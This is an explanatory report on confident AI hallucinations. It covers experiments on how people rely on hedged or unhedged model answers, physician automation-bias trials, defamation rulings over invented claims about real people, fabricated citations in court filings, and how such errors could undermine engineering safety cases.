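Kalai and colleagues spent US$2,778.56 on their experiment, which covered four models and five versions of each question. That is roughly three cents for each pair of answers, including the comparison and grading. They attribute the high cost to the reasoning the models do before answering. Three cents is trivial for a doctor with one important question but not for a free service that answers millions. A model given the confidence training is cheaper to run if it skips its written analysis. On questions of the type used in training, skipping it reduced the output of Damani and colleagues' model from 249 to 113 tokens per question. Its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09,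 still far below the 0.37 of the model trained only for correctness.

Training a model to abstain can remove a larger share of its right answers on harder questions. In Wei and colleagues' tests without documents, Qwen2.5-7B lost 15% of its right answers on Natural Questions, an easier set, after this training. On MuSiQue, where each question requires several facts and the model had been right only 7.9% of the time, it lost more than half. People who ask about low-data subjects would probably also lose a large share of the few right answers they used to get. But wrong answers on MuSiQue fell from 76.7% to 5.3%, so the model avoided about 17 errors for each right answer it lost.

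## Experiments on how readers respond to confident answers

Training a model to state its confidence helps only if readers act on what it states. Several groups have tested whether readers do, and how they respond when an answer expresses no doubt.

### What readers think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge a model's answers from its wording alone. Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which was calculated from its word probabilities and not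 shown to participants. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the results in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025).

In the table, separation is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance).

| Measure | Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | The model's own | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Separation | Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
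| Separation | Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error | The model's own | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error | Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error | Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Readers of the ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. This was partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, which lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy to 63%, compared with 85% in a broader sample. Anyone who judged the model by its usual performance would have trusted it too much. A user who moves from a well-known subject to an obscure one can make the same mistake.

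In a second experiment, the answers included phrases such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and the explanations varied in length. People trusted long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of about nine words. But the extra text did not help them spot errors, as separation was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements. Length is an especially poor guide to accuracy on obscure subjects, since GPT-5 wrote almost as much about rare rivers as about famous ones.

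To estimate the effect of matched wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's confidence. In these cases, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models. The researchers chose the cut-offs between "sure" and "not sure" that gave the best results on the same data, which overstates the method's benefit. For GPT-3.5, though, the average result over all the cut-offs they tried was still better than with ordinary explanations.

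### Answers with and without "I'm not sure"

People can rely more on a plain answer than on one that expresses some confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues measured how often people relied on an answer to a trivia question, depending on the phrase that introduced it. People relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and on "I'm sure it's" 88% of the time. They relied on the plain "I would answer it's" 68% of the time, more than on "I'm pretty sure it's" (52%). Reliance also depends on the language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimates the risk of overreliance by multiplying the chance that people rely on a confident phrase by how often models are overconfident. This risk is nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English.

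Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedges on longer answers. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer, and let them use any source. One group had no AI. The others saw answers presented as coming from a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong. In two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge didn't indicate whether the answer was right.

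The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows above it. It shows how often the AI could be wrong before participants would do better without it.

| | No AI | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants right, all questions | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Participants right when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| Participants right when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |
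| AI harmful if wrong more often than | – | 25% | 42% | 31% |

Participants accepted 67% of the AI's wrong answers when those answers had no hedges. First-person hedges lowered this to 52% and impersonal hedges to 60%, but only first-person hedges significantly improved overall accuracy. Even with hedges, participants did much worse than people without AI on the questions the AI got wrong.

The thresholds in the last row are rough, because they assume that people would react the same way to an AI that made more or fewer mistakes. But they suggest why unhedged answers are riskier on obscure subjects. In Kalai and colleagues' test, almost half of the answers GPT-5 gave on SimpleQA were wrong, well above the 25% at which unhedged answers began to do harm in this experiment.

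First-person hedges seem to have made participants warier of the whole system, while impersonal ones affected only the answers they were attached to. When a wrong answer had no hedge, participants in the first-person group still got the question right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that never saw hedges. The participants' own explanations fit this interpretation. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the hedges to limitations of the AI, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, which more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. Kim and colleagues also point to earlier research in which first-person messages engaged people more.

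People who saw first-person hedges were more cautious, but they were also less inclined to use the system again. Microsoft now includes such hedges in its design guidance, but tells designers to test them with real users because they can backfire.

### Physicians given wrong advice

Professional training gives only partial protection against wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

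Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. These figures average all six cases, so the loss on the three flawed cases was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the loss might have been larger still if all of them had.

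Every physician in that trial had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. Other studies suggest it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy well below baseline. Another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

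Researchers call this undue acceptance of machine advice "automation bias". It can occur without confident prose, since the radiologists were following a suggested category on a standard scale. Fluent, assured wording plausibly makes the bias worse, but the review found no study that tested this directly. The trial in Pakistan varied whether the advice was right, not how confident it sounded. The evidence that wording matters therefore comes mainly from lay participants.

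A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, did give some physicians signals of how reliable the model's advice was. In it, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on the average of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show which of the two signals helped. The ratings may also be less useful for a rare disease that appears little in the training data of all three models.

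### Possible costs of showing doubt

If a model hedges all the time, readers may learn to ignore its hedges. Kim and colleagues asked only eight questions in one session, which is too few to test this. The closest everyday example is the standing notice on chat products that the model can make mistakes. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) observe in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that users often accept wrong answers despite such notices. The notice is the same for every answer, so it gives users no reason to check one answer more carefully than another.

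More detailed warnings can also have unwanted effects. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions and GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Three groups saw the model's uncertainty in different forms, and a fourth saw none.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
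| The whole answer | 66% | no significant change | no significant change | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | no significant change | no significant change | 65% |

None of the uncertainty displays significantly changed accuracy. Marking individual words made participants agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. When the display showed uncertainty for each reasoning step, participants checked outside sources less often, perhaps because they felt they could judge the answer from the display. The uncertainty figures came from the model and were often too low for wrong answers, so better figures might have helped more.

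Hedges can also lead people to reject correct answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, an impersonal hedge on a correct answer reduced participants' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%, while on a wrong answer it raised accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. First-person hedges lowered accuracy by 3 or 4 points on correct answers and raised it by about 8 on wrong ones. With hedges placed at random, the gains were larger than the losses, but only because half of the answers were wrong. If a model is nearly always right, hedging at random would reduce readers' accuracy overall, so it should hedge mainly where it is likely to be wrong.

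Some professionals already make too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Explanations may help. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment with tutors and online participants, written reasons made people less likely to get a question wrong when the AI's suggestion was right. Highlighting parts of the text did not have this effect.

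Readers like refusals even less than hedged answers. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate 18 responses each, including true answers, deliberately false ones and, in most groups, refusals. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones but still found them more satisfying than refusals. Satisfaction was about 1.9 points lower for refusals than for answers, and 0.75 points lower for false answers than for true ones. Giving a reason made a refusal more acceptable, but only when refusals were rare.

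Participants also did not consider the answers of a system that sometimes refused any more accurate than those of a system that always answered. If the raters used in post-training also prefer a doubtful answer to none, training on their ratings could teach a model to guess. Nahar and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model to test it.

Participants in all these experiments had little to lose by being wrong, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently when asking about their own symptoms. But automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines, also occurs when the consequences are real. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on AI in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted an automated misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, this led to unnecessary drug treatment.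 The misdiagnoses came from automated electrocardiogram readings, so the study does not show how clinicians respond to a chatbot's prose.

### Why obscure subjects are the worst case

People usually ask about a low-data subject because they don't know the answer, so they have little to check the model's answer against. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, participants saw the model's answer and then chose their own. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Wording that matched the model's confidence helped participants recognise doubtful answers, but it did not raise their final accuracy because they had no better answer to give. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at judging the model's answers.

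Outside such a test, a reader who doubts an answer can look it up. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 93% of the people without AI said they had searched the internet themselves, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers. But a search about an obscure person may find nothing, or only the source of the model's error. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify.

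Correct answers on familiar subjects may lead readers to trust a model too much on obscure ones. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan on how people judge what a model knows. People generalise from what they have seen the model do, much as they would with a person. Someone who has received several correct answers about Einstein might therefore expect the same model to be right about a little-known physicist.

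These experiments mostly used medical questions and general knowledge, and Nahar and colleagues deliberately left out obscure topics, so the size of the effect on subjects with little training data is unknown. In law, *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues, without an experiment, that people who represent themselves in court describe their problems in the ways most likely to lead a model into error, and are also the least able to notice its errors. Someone without legal training may be convinced by an invented case that a lawyer might recognise as wrong, especially if it supports what they already believed about the law.

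## Recorded cases: false life stories and invented sources

Complaints and court records describe cases with more at stake than the reader experiments, both for people a model has made something up about and for people who pass its inventions on to a judge or client.

### A private man and an invented murder conviction

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian from Trondheim, had never held public office or done anything to attract public attention when he asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had been found dead in a pond near their home in December 2020, and that he was serving 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder a third son. noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, quoted the reply in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority and stated that nobody had ever accused Holmen of a crime.

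The reply also correctly said that Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and noyb found the age gap between the two supposed victims eerily close to the real one. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* says it is unclear where these details came from. Chance may explain part of the match. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so it is a reasonable guess for someone with a Norwegian name, and the reply calls him the father of two boys before it mentions a third.

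The correct details make the story more dangerous, wherever they came from, because an acquaintance who knew only Holmen's home town and family would see that both were correct. The complaint doesn't claim that anyone else received the answer, so the harm it documents is Holmen's distress and his fear that someone might read the story and believe it.

According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks about a person, and it no longer calls Holmen a murderer. noyb had argued that Norway should handle the complaint because OpenAI's small Irish office had no real control over the model, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission took over as lead authority. In late November 2026, 20 months after the complaint, noyb still listed it as pending, and the last logged step was from June 2025.

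### Correcting a record that may not exist

The complaint is based on the accuracy principle, Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that Norway also applies. A company that processes personal data must keep the data accurate and take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct errors without delay. noyb wants the authority to make OpenAI delete the false story, fine-tune the model to give accurate results about Holmen, and limit its use of his data in the meantime. It also suggests a fine.

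In an earlier case, from April 2024, noyb complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong birth date for a public figure, whom IAPP's *Ghosts in the algorithm* presumes to be noyb's founder, Max Schrems. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block it in answers to certain prompts. It also warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. noyb considers both measures insufficient because the GDPR also covers data that a company stores without showing to others, and a warning does not remove a legal duty.

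This argument assumes that the model contains a false record, but it may not contain one for a subject with little training data. If a model guesses a date as it writes, as DeepSeek-V3 seems to have done with Kalai's birthday, there is no stored date to erase. The false claim that Holmen was convicted of murder could have arisen in the same way. The duty would then have to apply to what the model does when it lacks information, and the practical ways to comply would be to abstain or to look the person up.

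Fine-tuning the model on facts about Holmen would at best correct its answers about him. Everyone else with an equally thin public record would have to discover the problem and complain separately. Fine-tuning could also make the model less accurate about other people, since Kaplan and colleagues found that new facts tend to overwrite old ones stored under similar names. noyb concedes that nobody could be sure of complete erasure unless OpenAI retrained the whole model. The central legal question is whether retraining would count as a "reasonable step", and the Irish authority has not yet answered it.

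Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine*, the court did not rule on the alleged GDPR violations. Dataconomy reports that, in response to a Canadian privacy investigation, OpenAI intends to clarify within six months how users can contest the accuracy of what ChatGPT tells them.

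### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 ChatGPT invented an accusation against Mark Walters, the well-known host of two nationally syndicated American radio programmes, when asked about a legal complaint newer than its training data. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked it to summarise the complaint, which was real and involved the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT at first replied that it could not open the link, but after more requests it produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

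Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in the state of Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, a law firm's overview, sets out her three grounds, each of which was enough to defeat the claim:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. He had seen repeated warnings, the output contained contradictions, and he confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false.
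2. Walters did not show that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence that it had been careless, and as a public figure he also had to show that it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.
3. Walters admitted that the statement had not harmed him. Riehl was the only person who received it, and according to the ABA Journal he never published it.

On the second ground, Walters argued that it was negligent to release a product that OpenAI knew would hallucinate. The judge replied that this argument would make a developer liable for every error, however much care it took. She gave weight to uncontested expert testimony that OpenAI led the industry in its efforts to reduce errors. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that a company of OpenAI's size largely sets the industry standard by which the court judges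 it.

The first ground matters most for other people. The blog points out that if a general warning is enough to stop a chatbot's statements from being defamatory, lawsuits of this kind cannot succeed. Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies* reads the ruling roughly that way. But the judge was describing one reader, who knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up and was well placed to check because he sat on the foundation's board. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar dentist has neither advantage, and Villavicencio and colleagues observe that people often accept wrong answers despite standing notices.

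The ruling also leaves open what would happen if many people received a false answer, if they believed it, or if the company had already received a complaint about it. In *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, Tedone (2026) still counted the ruling among the most significant on AI and defamation, but doubted that its reasoning would hold as people come to trust AI more.

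### Rulings in China, Germany and the United States in 2026

Courts in China have been less receptive to the argument that everyone knows AI makes mistakes. Baidu's search engine displayed an "AI Smart Answer" stating that the lawyer Li Xiaoliang had received a three-year prison sentence. *Large Libel Models Decision in China* (2026), a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court upheld a ruling against Baidu on 12 March 2026. Baidu had cited hallucination and the limits of the technology in its defence. The courts held it liable for the answer, which its AI had put together from other material, but not for ordinary "related searches". They ordered a written apology but awarded no money because Li had not proved any loss. Baidu did not comply voluntarily, and Li applied to have the order enforced.

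In the German case, the AI Overviews that appear above Google's search results associated two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps for some searches. The Regional Court of Munich found that the system had confused the publishers with other companies and asserted connections that none of the linked pages made. It therefore treated the text as Google's own statement and issued a temporary injunction against repeating the claims. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a speaker is not normally freed from liability because others could disprove the statement by further research, according to a report quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026).

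On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with a defamation suit against Google. He alleges that Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), the judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions the case raises for later. The ruling does not establish that Google is liable. Starbuck had also sued Meta over a chatbot's false statement that he took part in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and they settled in August 2025.

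| Court | Who could see the statement | Response to the defence that AI makes mistakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, May 2025 | One journalist | Accepted, for a reader who had been warned and had doubts | Judgment for OpenAI |
| Nanjing, March 2026 | Users of Baidu's search | Rejected | Apology, no damages |
| Munich, 2026 | Users of Google's search | Rejected | Temporary injunction |
| Delaware, July 2026 | Users of Bard, according to Starbuck | Not yet decided | Suit continues |

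The facts explain some of the disagreement. Riehl saw a private answer and distrusted it, while Baidu and Google displayed theirs to people searching. Neither Walters nor Li could prove a loss, which was one of the reasons Walters's whole claim failed in Georgia but only ruled out compensation for Li in Nanjing. The Munich publishers obtained an order to stop the statements, which helps someone with a small public profile more than a right to damages they may be unable to prove.

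The courts disagree most sharply over who must deal with the risk of error. The Georgia court expected an informed reader to verify the answer, while the Munich court held Google responsible for its answer even though readers could verify it. Neither approach is settled law, since one ruling comes from a single trial court and the other is temporary. The Nanjing court did not specify what a company must do to avoid fault.

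One of Starbuck's claims may rest on a confident error by the chatbot. He alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model, and says this appeared in the chatbot's own answers. The judge declined to dismiss the allegation before either side had gathered evidence. But Google's internal decisions about one activist are unlikely to appear in the model's training text, so the model's answers about its own design are no more trustworthy than its answers about a little-known person's career.

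By June 2026 there had been nine such suits in the United States, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026). One was filed after Microsoft's Bing confused the technologist Jeffery Battle with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, and the court sent the case to arbitration. In another, the solar company Wolf River Electric alleges that customers left after a Google AI answer falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company. If Wolf River can prove this, it will have the evidence of financial harm that Walters and Li lacked.

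### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers have also relied on material that models invented. In 2023 a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited court decisions made up by ChatGPT. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting such cases in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that his database contained 2,334 of them by 23 November 2026.

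Each entry in Charlotin's database is a decision in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, though Charlotin also includes some in which the use of AI was not confirmed. Many ended in no more than a warning. The legal-data company Vaquill (2026) downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted the American entries.

| American entries | Number | Share |
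|---|---|---|
| All | 1,492 | 100% |
| Filed by people representing themselves | 885 | 59% of all |
| Involving lawyers | 587 | 39% of all |
| Lawyers' entries with a professional sanction | 116 | 20% of lawyers' entries |
| Lawyers' entries with a penalty or fee award | 158 | 27% of lawyers' entries |

The median payment was $3,000 and the largest $110,204. Judges often based the punishment on how the lawyer behaved after someone noticed the error. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. A Colorado lawyer who discovered his own false citations, kept quiet and then blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day, of which he served 90 days.

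Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis of 3,609 errors in American cases. About 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 26% misrepresented real cases, and 20% were false quotations. The last two kinds are harder to notice because the cited case exists.

Specialised software does not remove the risk. Most of the lawyers' entries don't identify the tool. Of the 117 that do, about half mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, but roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Westlaw.

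### How inventions get past reviewers

Invented material has also appeared in court orders, which carry more authority than a party's brief. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit removed a judge from a lawsuit over Mississippi's restrictions on diversity teaching. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), his court had issued a temporary order that cited a nonexistent appeal decision, misquoted the law it was blocking and attributed declarations to people who don't exist. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool, and his court admitted that the draft should never have gone on the record. His court called the errors clerical, but the Fifth Circuit disagreed and also cancelled a later injunction.

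In another case from Charlotin's database, the Supreme Court of Georgia set aside a trial court's order in May 2026 after finding invented and misrepresented cases. The entry attributes the use of AI to both a prosecutor and a judge. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The citation apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory.

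Consultants have made the same kind of mistake. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* that a KPMG publication about artificial intelligence was full of AI hallucinations. KPMG is one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the errors.

These errors got through because nobody compared the text with its source, or because someone did and failed to act. Invented cases are easy to check for. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free service that matches citations against more than 18 million on record and flags those it can't find. It does not check whether a real case supports the argument, so someone still has to read the case to find out. No similar database covers the lives of private people, and no opposing lawyer has a reason to look for errors in what is written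 about them.

### Why the count gives neither a rate nor a trend

The cases show that people act on false answers and that trained professionals can miss them, but not how often either happens. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* calculates a rate of about one in 41,000 by dividing the roughly 955 American entries then in the database by the roughly 40 million American cases filed since the start of 2023. With October's 1,492 entries and the same denominator, the rate would be about one in 27,000. Both calculations include the many cases in which nobody used AI and leave out every fabrication that went unnoticed, so they are little help in estimating how often a model gets an obscure point of law wrong.

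The number of decisions rose steeply before it fell. At the end of December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712, about 90% of them written that year. In 2026 Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and does not think the cases are numerous, all things considered.

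He may be right about the decline, but the counts alone can't confirm it. The quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. Bloomberg had reported only 712, so about 230 older decisions seem to have been added later, and the counts for the latest quarters may grow in the same way. Charlotin finds cases through referrals and targeted searches, so the publicity his database received in 2025 probably brought in more reports and made the earlier rise look steeper than it was. Judges may also stop writing about an error once it becomes routine.

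The kinds of errors models make may also be changing. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. Such mistakes look like ordinary legal writing, and few would appear in a database that mostly records fake citations.

False references in print can increase even as models improve. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises a November 2026 report in *Nature* on researchers who checked 20 models for known flaws. The newest models almost never invented academic sources. But Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, warned that invented references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people now use language models, including older ones.

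## What confident errors do to a safety argument

People discovered the invented citations in court filings by looking them up. In safety engineering, an error that nobody checks for can stay in the documents until the equipment fails.

A safety case usually begins with the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and breaks it down into smaller claims, for example that engineers have found every significant hazard of an infusion pump and that the design controls each of them. Test results, calculations and analyses support the smallest claims. Many of the statements in a safety case come from the hazard log, a running list of what could go wrong, what could cause it and what prevents it. Suppose a language model helped write the log, which includes the claim that a certain valve closes when it loses power. If the valve actually stays open, the argument can be well structured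 and its conclusion still false.

### Detected and undetected failures

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electrical, electronic and programmable equipment working correctly. Engineers who use it call a failure dangerous if it can stop a safety function from working when someone needs it, and they divide dangerous failures by whether automatic self-tests detect them. Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage*, a glossary entry, gives the formulas. If λ_D is the rate of dangerous failures and DC, the diagnostic coverage, is the fraction that the self-tests detect, then

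λ_DD = λ_D × DC (detected)

λ_DU = λ_D × (1 − DC) (undetected)

A boiler may have a sensor that shuts it down when the pressure gets too high. If the sensor's wire breaks, the signal drops to a value that no working sensor would give, so the controller can recognise the fault and shut the boiler down. If the sensor sticks at a normal reading, nothing looks wrong until someone tests it or the pressure rises. Because this difference matters, one of the standard's measures, the safe failure fraction, groups detected dangerous failures with safe ones, as Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous* explains.

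A confident error in a hazard log is like a stuck sensor, because the fault can go unnoticed. "I don't know" is more like a broken wire, because the engineer can see the need to look elsewhere. The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience has roughly the form of 1 − DC, where DC is diagnostic coverage. That would put GPT-6.2 Astra's coverage at about 41% and Gemini 4 Argon's at about 96%.

The comparison with diagnostic coverage shouldn't go much further, because diagnostic coverage describes hardware that breaks at random, at rates engineers can estimate from large numbers of identical parts. A false sentence in a hazard log is a systematic fault, like a design mistake, and is there from the start.

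### The argument in steps

The argument that unmarked errors weaken a safety case runs as follows:

1. A model's error rate depends on how well documented a subject is, which the user cannot see.
2. An average benchmark score therefore does not limit the errors it makes about an obscure component.
3. False statements are worded like true ones, so reviewers don't know where to look.
4. Agreement from another model is weak confirmation, because that model learned from similar text.
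5. Engineers must therefore check nearly every statement against another source, or rest the safety case on statements they have no good reason to trust.

These claims are not equally well supported.

### Questions about an obscure engineer

Specialists in dependable computing have tested ChatGPT on a subject with very little documentation: Percy Ludgate (1883–1922), an Irish accountant who designed a mechanical computer. Everything researchers have discovered about him is in two papers and one edited book, according to *ChatGPT's astonishing fabrications about Percy Ludgate*, BCS's announcement of a talk by Brian Randell, a computer scientist known for his work on fault tolerance. Coghlan, Randell and O'Boyle (2023) published ChatGPT's replies to twelve prompts about Ludgate in *ChatGPT's Astonishing Fabrications about Percy Ludgate*.

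ChatGPT described Ludgate as a civil engineer with an engineering degree from Cork. When asked for evidence, it withdrew the claim about the degree but supported the career with a nonexistent *Irish Times* article of 14 October 1922, supplying the page number, headline and text on request. It also denied that Ludgate had been an accountant. When told that he had, it apologised and cited a nonexistent 1915 letter in which he supposedly mentioned his experience in accountancy. The full text it had given for this letter a few prompts earlier didn't mention accountancy.

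These replies are more worrying for a safety case than a wrong biography would be, because a reviewer's job is to ask for the evidence. Checking the citations was also slow. Coghlan reported that it took two full days of his time and the help of an archivist who fetched the papers from a remote store. Randell passed on this account in a message that Cortada (2025) quotes on a mailing list for historians of computing.

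In *Ludgate podcast created by AI*, Randell, Coghlan and O'Boyle (2024) counted 1,007 of 2,086 words as fabricated, or 48%. They then gave four documents about Ludgate to NotebookLM, a Google tool that works from supplied texts, and judged the resulting podcast very accurate, with a few mistakes. They infer that hallucinations increase sharply as information becomes scarce, "perhaps exponentially". Two trials with different products can't show whether the increase is exponential, but the direction agrees with most of the larger tests about real people. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a secondary summary, reports that Walter Tichy repeated the questions with Claude 3 in July 2024 and found only 7% of 3,107 words to be fabricated. An engineer who knows where one model is weak may therefore have to learn the next model's weaknesses separately.

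A smaller example comes from *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, a presentation by two NASA researchers (Graydon and Lehman, 2025). It shows part of Google's AI overview for a search on safety cases for PES. Here PES presumably stands for "programmable electronic systems", the kind of equipment that IEC 61508 covers. The overview expanded it as "Personal Protective Equipment", described claims, evidence and argument reasonably well, and ended by mentioning masks and gloves. Neither this example nor the Ludgate test gives an error rate for obscure components, and safety engineers don't seem to have published one.

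Users can sometimes guess that a model had little training data on a subject, such as a valve made for a single factory. This is harder to guess for a common part whose manual is confidential, or for a famous standard that is sold and not freely published, such as DO-178C for aircraft software. The training data may include a lot of commentary on such a standard but little of its text, so the model could identify the standard but not reliably state what a particular clause requires.

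### What an average score leaves open

If a share w of the questions in a benchmark concerns obscure subjects, the average error rate is

e = w × e_obscure + (1 − w) × e_common

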